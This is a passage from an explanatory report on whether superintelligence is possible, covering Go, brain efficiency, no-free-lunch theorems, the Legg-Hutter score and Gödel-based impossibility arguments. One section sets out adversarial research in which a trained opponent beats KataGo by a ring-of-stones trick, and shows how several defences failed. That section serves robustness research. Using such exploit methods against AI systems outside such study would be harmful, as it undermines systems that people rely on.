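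The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and it scores them with a program of the kind that players were learning from, so moves in that program's style may score too high. Traditional play had not been entirely static either. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites work on 300 years of recorded games in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, and did so much faster after 2017.

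Players got better after 2016 with the same brains, so part of what had held them back was missing knowledge. The study is strong evidence that generations of experts can stay well below an attainable level without noticing, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of the brain itself. Better evidence of those limits is that the top professionals have trained with these programs for years and still can't beat them in ordinary play.

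### Programs that lose to a trick

A Go program that is superhuman in ordinary play can still have weaknesses that an opponent can learn to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

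The adversary is a bad Go player that amateurs beat easily. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo fails to defend. Human experts learned this strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

An amateur can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings give each player a single number, so they cannot represent a circle like this. The forecast of one point in 1,600 games applies to opponents who play normally, not to one who has found a weakness.

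Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to close the hole in three ways.

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training | A new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version by a different trick, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version using rings, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
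| The researchers alternated nine rounds of attack and defence | A freshly trained adversary won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
| They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer | It also lost to ring attacks |

Each defence that involved extra training worked against the attacks covered in that training but failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the ring. Human players can see through those variations fairly easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to handle an opponent who plays strangely.

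The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because KataGo's network does not change between games, whereas a professional who lost this way twice would try to find out why. The failures also do not make human play the upper limit, because a player with KataGo's general strength and an amateur's understanding of rings would beat both KataGo and human players. But they do show that a machine can be far better than every human on average and still fail where a beginner would not. If the definition of superintelligence requires being reliably better than humans, KataGo does not meet it, even in Go.

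### Whether faster means smarter

Much of the machine's advantage is speed. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but a mediocre mathematician may work for a year and still miss what a great one sees in an afternoon. Speed also helps less when possibilities multiply. If each further decision in a plan doubles the number of plans to check, a planner running a thousand times faster can look only about ten decisions further ahead in the same time.

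KataGo's operators can vary how long it searches while leaving its network unchanged. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 steps of search per move, it is much stronger than the best human. In this case, extra computation made a very good player superhuman without further training. But it did not remove the blind spot, because the adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. Outside games, extra computation may also bring smaller and smaller gains.

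### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Cannell raises a different objection, that the brain is already near the practical limits physics sets for a computer of its kind. He starts from Landauer's limit, a result in thermodynamics which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts, a tiny amount.

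He argues that real machines need more than the minimum energy, because a switch that uses only that much gives the wrong result about half the time. A reliable switch may need a full electronvolt. Signals also lose energy along the wiring, which makes up most of both brains and chips. Synapses perform something like multiplication with noisy analogue signals, and he estimates that doing this to 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. He calculates that the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its wiring and about the same for its synapses. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, so by his estimates it uses perhaps ten times the minimum.

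This would also explain why neurons are slow. If the brain's circuits ran a thousand times faster, they would use a thousand times the power. Cannell calculates that a brain running at a processor's gigahertz speed would need 10 megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun. On this view, slow neurons evolved because they allow the brain to have a very large memory that runs on very little power.

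*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a detailed reply, objects that these energy requirements come from particular designs, not from physics. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit reliably. An 8-bit digital multiplication needs at least about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue version. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

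Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which do not recover that energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The remaining dispute is mostly about engineering. Nobody knows whether computers that recover their energy will ever be practical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, said that his colleagues regard the best-known approach as a non-starter. He also presumed that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of the body's supply. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, another physicist the foundation consulted, thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Both could be right, since evolution may have done very well with living cells, which are a poor material for computing.

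If Cannell is right about conventional machines, they can't get much more computation from each joule of energy than a brain does. But a data centre can use millions of times more energy than a brain, and Cannell himself expects the world could eventually power up to a trillion brain-sized agents. His argument is about how little energy machines would need to overtake people and how suddenly they could do it. It doesn't imply that machine intelligence must stop at the human level.

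Energy use also doesn't determine how well a brain thinks, since people differ widely in ability on much the same 20 watts. Cannell's essay explicitly excludes the efficiency of the methods people learn for discovering a theory or weighing evidence. A machine that used better methods could outthink a person even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

### Shortcuts, and the brain as a guide

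Some of the brain's apparent faults may be good solutions. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass has to decide whether to run. If staying near a predator would do it a thousand times as much harm as running away, it should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. It will nearly always be wrong about the predator, but it will outlive a rival that waits for stronger evidence. A person can also catch a ball without calculating its path, by running so that the ball stays at a steady angle in view, which takes almost no thought. A designer who removed every such shortcut might produce a slower and worse mind.

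This weakens any argument that only counts human errors. It does less to defend the answer of 95% in the medical example, where people have time to calculate and gain nothing from the wrong answer. Shortcuts work well in the conditions that shaped them, but a mind that could also tell when to abandon them would do better.

Even the slowness of speech may have been useful. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people had to develop deep internal models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little. A machine with fast connections may never need such models and so may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human data do seem to acquire human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether this is enough.

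Sceptics can also use the premise that the brain is imperfect to argue against the optimists. If the brain is a collection of improvised fixes, copying it will reproduce the fixes, and studying it may not reveal any general principle that engineers could improve on. A worse-designed brain would therefore leave more room for improvement but give engineers less guidance on how to achieve it. Cannell, by contrast, thinks that the brain is close to optimal, and so expects successful AI to become more like it.

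Engineers managed without that guide in chess and Go, but the rules of those games define exactly what counts as winning. This let AlphaGo Zero improve by playing against itself. Most of what people use their intelligence for has no rules that define success so exactly.

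## Whether there is a general intelligence to surpass

People who think superintelligence is possible usually treat intelligence as something that one mind can have more of than another. Some critics argue instead that "intelligence" is a loose name for many specialised abilities, so "smarter than humans" either has no clear meaning or describes something that no single machine could be.

### Many abilities and no ladder

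Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes a well-known version of this objection in his essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He complains that people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, a genius higher up and AI about to climb past both. He invites readers to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and several other animals by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that would settle the order, because each animal is good at different things. He writes that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person.

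Kelly makes the same point about narrow superhuman systems such as calculators and search engines. He expects future AI to be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

The animal examples show that no single scale ranks every pair of minds, but some pairs can still be ranked clearly. If Ann beats Bob at arithmetic, chess, languages and everything else tested, she is more capable than he is, however the subjects are weighted. If Bob wins at even one subject, which of them is more capable depends on the weights. The definitions of superintelligence above mostly require a machine to beat people at essentially every task, so they make sense even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

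Kelly also argues that no such machine can exist. His reason is that engineers can never optimise every feature of a design at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

A superintelligence has to outperform humans, which it could do even if the best specialised programs outperformed it, so the point about specialised minds uses the wrong comparison. A machine that played chess slightly worse than the top chess engine and predicted protein shapes slightly worse than AlphaFold would still be far better than any person at both. The comparison with physical machines is more relevant because it compares machines with people. But few people have had a reason to build one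 machine that sprints, lifts and threads needles when three machines will do, and a computer can gain a skill by loading more software, without new mechanical parts.

Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. Superhuman Go programs show that humans are not at the maximum in at least one ability. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls his case unconvincing and says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually.

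### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel published a related essay in July 2017 and has since updated it on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks most of Kelly's objections follow from the single idea that intelligence is adaptation to a small subset of all possible problems.

Hoel asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than any creature now living there. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Anyone can define such an organism, but evolution cannot produce it, because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in others. He believes the same is true of superintelligence. No single brain or network could play perfect Go, instantly spot two matching pixels on a noisy screen, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers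 and tell a funny story. He cites work by Julian Togelius, who studies intelligence by building AIs that play computer games. In one of Togelius's comparisons, none of the simple programs did well across all the games.

Superintelligence is more like an organism that outdoes one particular species in that species' own habitat, as invasive species regularly do. It does not have to beat the champion of every environment, as the superorganism does, or be perfect at Go, as Hoel's imagined network does.

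A reader commenting on the essay made the related point that trade-offs are unavoidable at the boundary of what is possible, where improving one ability always worsens another, but that humans may be far inside that boundary. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, although the same trade-offs apply to both.

Hoel has since conceded that individual systems now do well at many tasks without the kind of switching between modules he had described, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But if one system can match people in every area, he needs a specific reason why trade-offs would stop progress soon afterwards, and a general principle about trade-offs is not enough.

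### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel named his principle after the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. The version for learning states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally.

A small example shows why. A castaway on an island finds red, blue and green berries. Each colour is either safe or poisonous, so there are eight possible islands. She has tested the red and blue berries and has to guess whether the green ones are safe. The table compares two rules she might use.

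| Red | Blue | Green | Rule 1: green is like blue | Rule 2: green is unlike blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
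| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Every rule is right on four of the eight islands, because whatever she has found out about the red and blue berries, two islands are still possible, and the green berries are safe on exactly one of them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by the same kind of counting. There are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> functions that assign one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs. After *m* observations, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> of them still fit. For any input not yet seen, exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of the remaining functions give each possible output, so every guess is right for one in *k* of them. In the berry example, *n* is 3, *k* is 2 and *m* is 2.

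They also give a larger example, with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. Most people would guess 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers.

These results assume that every function is equally likely. Suppose instead that berries on the same island tend to be alike. The two islands where all three colours match have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. Rule 1 is now right with probability 2/3 and rule 2 with probability 1/3. If the red and blue berries are both safe, the green ones are safe with probability 3/4. One learner is now better than the other, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem doesn't apply to this case.

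Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot work out which problems are likely from experience alone, because doing so is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. In an infinite population, every possible function is equally common, and each creature computes one of them. Each day the creatures receive one input, and those that give the wrong output die. After three days all the survivors are right about those three inputs, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Real evolution started with a bias, because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones. Every learner, including the human brain, ultimately depends on some bias that it did not get from data.

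The theorem therefore applies to people as much as to machines. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weights, a person does no better than a lizard or random guessing. A machine can still outperform people on the problems they actually face, either by applying the human bias towards simple patterns with more memory and computing power or by having a bias that fits the world better. It would do correspondingly worse on problems where the world's usual patterns fail, but people seldom need to solve those.

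### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has objected to the term AGI for some time. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he went further on a podcast and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the speed or memory to search through many sequences of moves.

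Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could generate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it meets, but he thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen.

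LeCun and three co-authors answered him in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people are general in either sense. Even if the brain approximates a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

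A brain can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. A function with *n* yes-or-no inputs gives an answer for each of 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. If each answer is also yes or no, there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> such functions. Three inputs allow 256 functions and ten allow about 10<sup>308</sup>. With 50 inputs, far fewer than the roughly one million fibres in the optic nerve alone, a full table of answers for just one function takes about 1.13 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. Cannell estimated that the brain can store at most 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A brain that used all its storage for this one kind of task could therefore represent fewer than one in 2<sup>100,000,000,000,000</sup> of the possible 50-input functions.

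The count is correct, but it applies equally to computers. Nearly all of these functions are patternless, so the only way to store one is to store its whole table. Even a machine with a thousand times the brain's memory could not store the table for a function with ten more inputs than the brain can handle. The argument shows that nothing physical is universal, but it gives no reason to think a machine could not beat people at the tiny share of functions that anyone uses.

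Hassabis's reply has a weakness too, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and few people would call it generally intelligent. Most people use "generality" to mean something between the two definitions, the ability to learn a wide range of useful tasks given a reasonable amount of time and evidence. LeCun and his co-authors grant that people have an "incredible ability" to adapt within the range of tasks they evolved for, and Hassabis grants that finite systems specialise, so much of their disagreement is about what "general" means.

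The chess example helps the case for superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues write that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to create. If the best human is poor at chess by any objective standard, people may be equally far from the best possible performance at other tasks.

### A score for every computable task

One way to give "general" an exact meaning is to list every task and fix a weight for each. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007. Both are among Genewein's co-authors on the DeepMind report, and Hutter is also one of the three authors of the no-free-lunch proof above. They surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and concluded that it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence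 Measure* (2011) gives their formula, the Legg-Hutter score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(*π*) | The score of the agent *π* |
| *π* | The agent, which chooses each action on the basis of what has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, which responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards |
| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer program can generate, with a limit on the total reward |
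| *K*(*μ*) | The length in bits of the shortest program that generates *μ* on a chosen reference machine, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in *μ* |

The sum includes the agent's expected reward in each of these environments, multiplied by a weight. The weight halves with each extra bit in the environment's program, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

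Suppose only two environments existed, a maze with a 2-bit program and a card game with a 3-bit program. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B earns 0.5 and 0.8. A's score is 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.25, and B's is 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.225. The formula ranks A higher, although each agent is better at one of the tasks. Kelly says nobody can produce this kind of ranking for animals.

However, the ranking depends on the reference machine. Another machine might need 2 bits to generate the card game and 3 to generate the maze. A would then score 0.1625 and B 0.2625, which reverses the order.

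In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his proof that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment and any margin *ε*, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score lies between half its value in that environment and that half plus *ε*. If the environment is a chess tournament, the score measures almost only chess ability, and a chess engine outranks every human. Hibbard mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states as a possible remedy.

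Defenders of the score point out that any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, which adds only a fixed length to each program. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit for this reason, but that it may matter in practice. It can, because a 1,000-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>1,000</sup>. Ebtekar and colleagues address the same problem in prediction theory by giving the reference machine access to all the information the observer already has, so whatever the observer can easily look up counts as simple. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but the result then depends on the observer.

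AIXI, an agent Hutter defined mathematically, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability. It revises these probabilities after each observation, then chooses the action with the best expected long-term reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI gets the most reward in the weighted average across environments, not in every environment. A specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually wins as the range of tests broadens, provided it has had the same training data. So even the most generally intelligent agent possible in theory is not the best at everything, which is roughly what Hoel's principle predicts.

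No computer can run AIXI. Weighing its hypotheses would require determining what every possible program will output, and some programs run forever without producing anything more. Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, and the same is true of telling whether a program will ever produce more output. A predictor that runs on a computer can't be perfect either. Another program can run the predictor, check which answer it gives the higher probability and output the opposite, so for every such predictor there is some sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step.

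Programs can approximate AIXI, and more computing power improves the approximation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The score gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine, but it is incomputable, so nobody can use it directly to test which real systems are more intelligent. Hoel suspects that every human, Einstein included, would score low because most possible problems resemble the one about matching pixels, though nobody can check whether he is right.

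### Whether abilities rise together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial puzzles. A single common factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation among people on a varied set of tests. Hoel accepts that IQ, which largely reflects this factor, is stable through life and predicts much of what people associate with intelligence. But he considers it useless for rating a superintelligence.

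The factor describes how people differ from each other, and it need not correspond to any one thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise when each test draws on many small, independent abilities and the tests share some of them. Correlations among people also do not carry over to other kinds of mind. For example, people who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a calculator can do arithmetic without having any vocabulary.

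Scores on AI benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes a capabilities index that puts models on a single scale. The underlying method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the model's score from the difference, much as Elo ratings predict the result of a chess game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C*−*D*)</sup>)

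Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so the models do not all have to take the same tests. Genewein and colleagues call this "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound way to extrapolate progress across different models and tests. The method would be of little use if models' scores on different benchmarks were unrelated.

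The pattern could also arise because newer models generally have more computing power and better training than older ones, so they improve at many things at once, and because rival companies train on similar text and aim at the same benchmarks. Height and vocabulary similarly rise together as children grow. A formula with only one number per model also cannot reveal a second kind of ability, even if one exists. The index is therefore good evidence that present methods improve many abilities together, but weak evidence that a single quantity underlies them.

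AI systems' uneven abilities are evidence against intelligence being a single quantity. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis said that the models of the time were very strong in some things but "surprisingly weak" in others, and that an AGI should be more consistent. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, later said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he still found them unable to learn from experience. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones is an extreme case of unevenness within a single game.

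If one underlying ability determined performance on every task, these gaps should not exist. But an uneven system can keep improving until even its weakest ability exceeds the human level. Whether a machine becomes superintelligent in the strict sense depends on how far its weakest abilities lag behind the others, which an index of average capability does not measure.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

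Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They classify definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. They also classify them by which tasks count, which can be all tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks in either group. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that the popular ones don't meet all three requirements.

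| Definition | Why they reject it |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible, because no finite system can be strong at all computable tasks |
| Hassabis: doing pretty much any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent, because human abilities are not general |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not measurable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

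The first criticism is unfair to Legg and Hutter because their score is a scale, so one agent can score higher than another even if both are far from the top.

The team proposes replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that are beyond them. The team would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. The definition is closest to that of AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence depends on its situation, but the team objects to his calling such an ability general.

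The team's case for specialisation rests partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on limited resources. Training one network on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the same capacity and performance falls. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. The team concludes that different AIs should predict protein structures and fold laundry. But some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and the team counts this as specialisation too. By that standard, whether something is one general system or a group of specialists depends largely on where someone draws the system's boundary.

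The proposed measure has the same difficulty as comparing Kelly's animals. If one system learns languages faster than another but surgery more slowly, someone has to decide which skill matters more. The team avoids the word "general", but its measure still requires weighting the skills. Among tasks beyond human ability, the team includes only those with "utility", which it does not define.

The proposal is also far more optimistic about machines than its rejection of generality suggests. "Any task humans can do" includes physical work, so it covers more than the cognitive tasks in the Future of Life Institute's definition of superintelligence. LeCun does not expect language models to reach this goal, but he and his co-authors chose it partly because they consider it feasible. The main difference from superintelligence is that the system only has to be able to learn each task, not be good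 at all of them at once. Its operator could train a separate copy for each task, and together the copies would outperform people at everything people do. Genewein and colleagues would let such a collection count as a single ASI if it also beat large groups of experts. Whether that is practical depends on the cost of training so many copies and on how well they could work together on problems that need several skills.

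## Claimed proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

Some critics accept that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning but claim to have proved that no machine could match people. If they are right, superintelligence is also impossible, because it would have to beat people at essentially every cognitive task.

Their arguments target different claims on the earlier list of four. One argument is that a theorem in logic shows that a digital computer cannot realise a human-level mind. Another is that even if a computer could run such a mind, nobody could produce one from data in a realistic time. A third is that nobody can obtain the mathematical models needed to build one.

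Since superintelligence only requires performance, a proof that no machine can behave like a person would not settle whether one could outperform people.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

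Gödel numbered all statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also describe what a system can prove. For any such system *S*, he then constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*S* cannot prove *G*". If *S* proved *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. That would contradict *G*, so *S* would be inconsistent. A consistent *S* therefore cannot prove *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

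J. R. Lucas, the philosopher who denied that the brain is a machine, applied the theorem to minds in a 1961 paper.

1. A computer that proves mathematical statements is working within some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, the computer can never prove that system's *G*.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. Therefore no computer can do everything that a human mathematician can.

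Engineers could add *G* to the computer's axioms, but the enlarged system would have a new unprovable statement, and Lucas would find that one too. Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*.

Critics mostly reject the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true if *S* is consistent. The computer can prove this conditional too, because the reasoning is ordinary mathematics. To assert *G* itself, the mathematician has to know that *S* is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and critics doubt that people can establish theirs either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

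Mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but Lucas's argument concerns a system that reproduces everything a mathematician can do. Such a system might be a program as complicated as a brain, and nobody could read through it and see that it never contradicts itself. Experts can be wrong about the consistency of even simple axioms. In 1902 Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, was about to publish the second volume of a work deriving arithmetic from basic laws of logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that those laws led to a contradiction.

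Lucas replied that people are basically consistent because they give up a belief once they notice it leads to a contradiction, but a machine could do the same. Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it sets no limit on a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them.

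People also have blind spots of the kind that Lucas found in machines. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. The fact that everyone else can consistently say so doesn't show that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid the problem of inspecting the system. Suppose a mathematician learns that her methods are equivalent to a system *F*. She believes her methods are sound, meaning they prove only truths. She therefore also trusts *F* with the added statement "I am *F*", and concludes that the enlarged system's *G* is true. But she reached this conclusion using only her own methods and the added statement, so the enlarged system has proved its own *G*, which a sound system cannot do. Penrose concludes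 that she is not *F*.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the error is her belief that she knows her own methods to be sound. That belief alone leads to a contradiction, so she can give it up and still be a machine. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had similarly argued in 1967 that the theorem may show that if people are machines, they cannot know which machines they are. Gödel himself concluded only, in a 1951 lecture, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. He favoured the first option but did not claim to have proved it.

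Even if Lucas were right, his argument would show only that a machine cannot prove statements like its own *G*. A machine with that limit could still design better drugs than any chemist. Penrose would answer that seeing the truth of *G* takes the same understanding that people use everywhere else, so a machine without it should fail much more widely. Gödel's theorem does not support that claim about wider performance.

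### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume, contrary to Lucas, that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do. They claim to prove that finding such a program is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow impossibly fast with the size of the problem. Trying every possible program, for example, fails for this reason, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> programs only 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

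The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for of what people do in various situations, with no errors or bias in the data. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

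| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, drawn at random and described in *n* bits |
| *A*(*s*) | What the program does in that situation |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours |
| *B*<sub>*s*</sub> | The behaviours that a person might show in that situation |
| *ε*(*n*) | The margin by which the program has to beat chance |

The vertical bars denote the number of behaviours in a set. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, a program that picks at random will look human 1% of the time. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. With 1,000-bit situations and a margin of 1/*n*, Dr. Ingenia succeeds if her program looks human 1.1% of the time. Her method also doesn't have to find such a program reliably.

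Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no fast method can meet even this low standard by connecting it to a known hard problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a yes-or-no label. They promise that either a short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which.
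2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. A fast solution to it would give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of work. Most computer scientists believe that no such solution exists, though nobody has proved it.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it these examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
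4. If the best program beats chance, the perfect program almost certainly exists. If not, it almost certainly doesn't. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so she cannot have one.

The team concludes that any AI built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They extend this result to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and they call current systems "decoys". They argue that building a mind in parts would not help, because any fast way to make and join the parts would also be a fast way to make the whole. They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle and mainly dispute the claim that it is inevitable.

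### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those examples, in which case there would be no contradiction.

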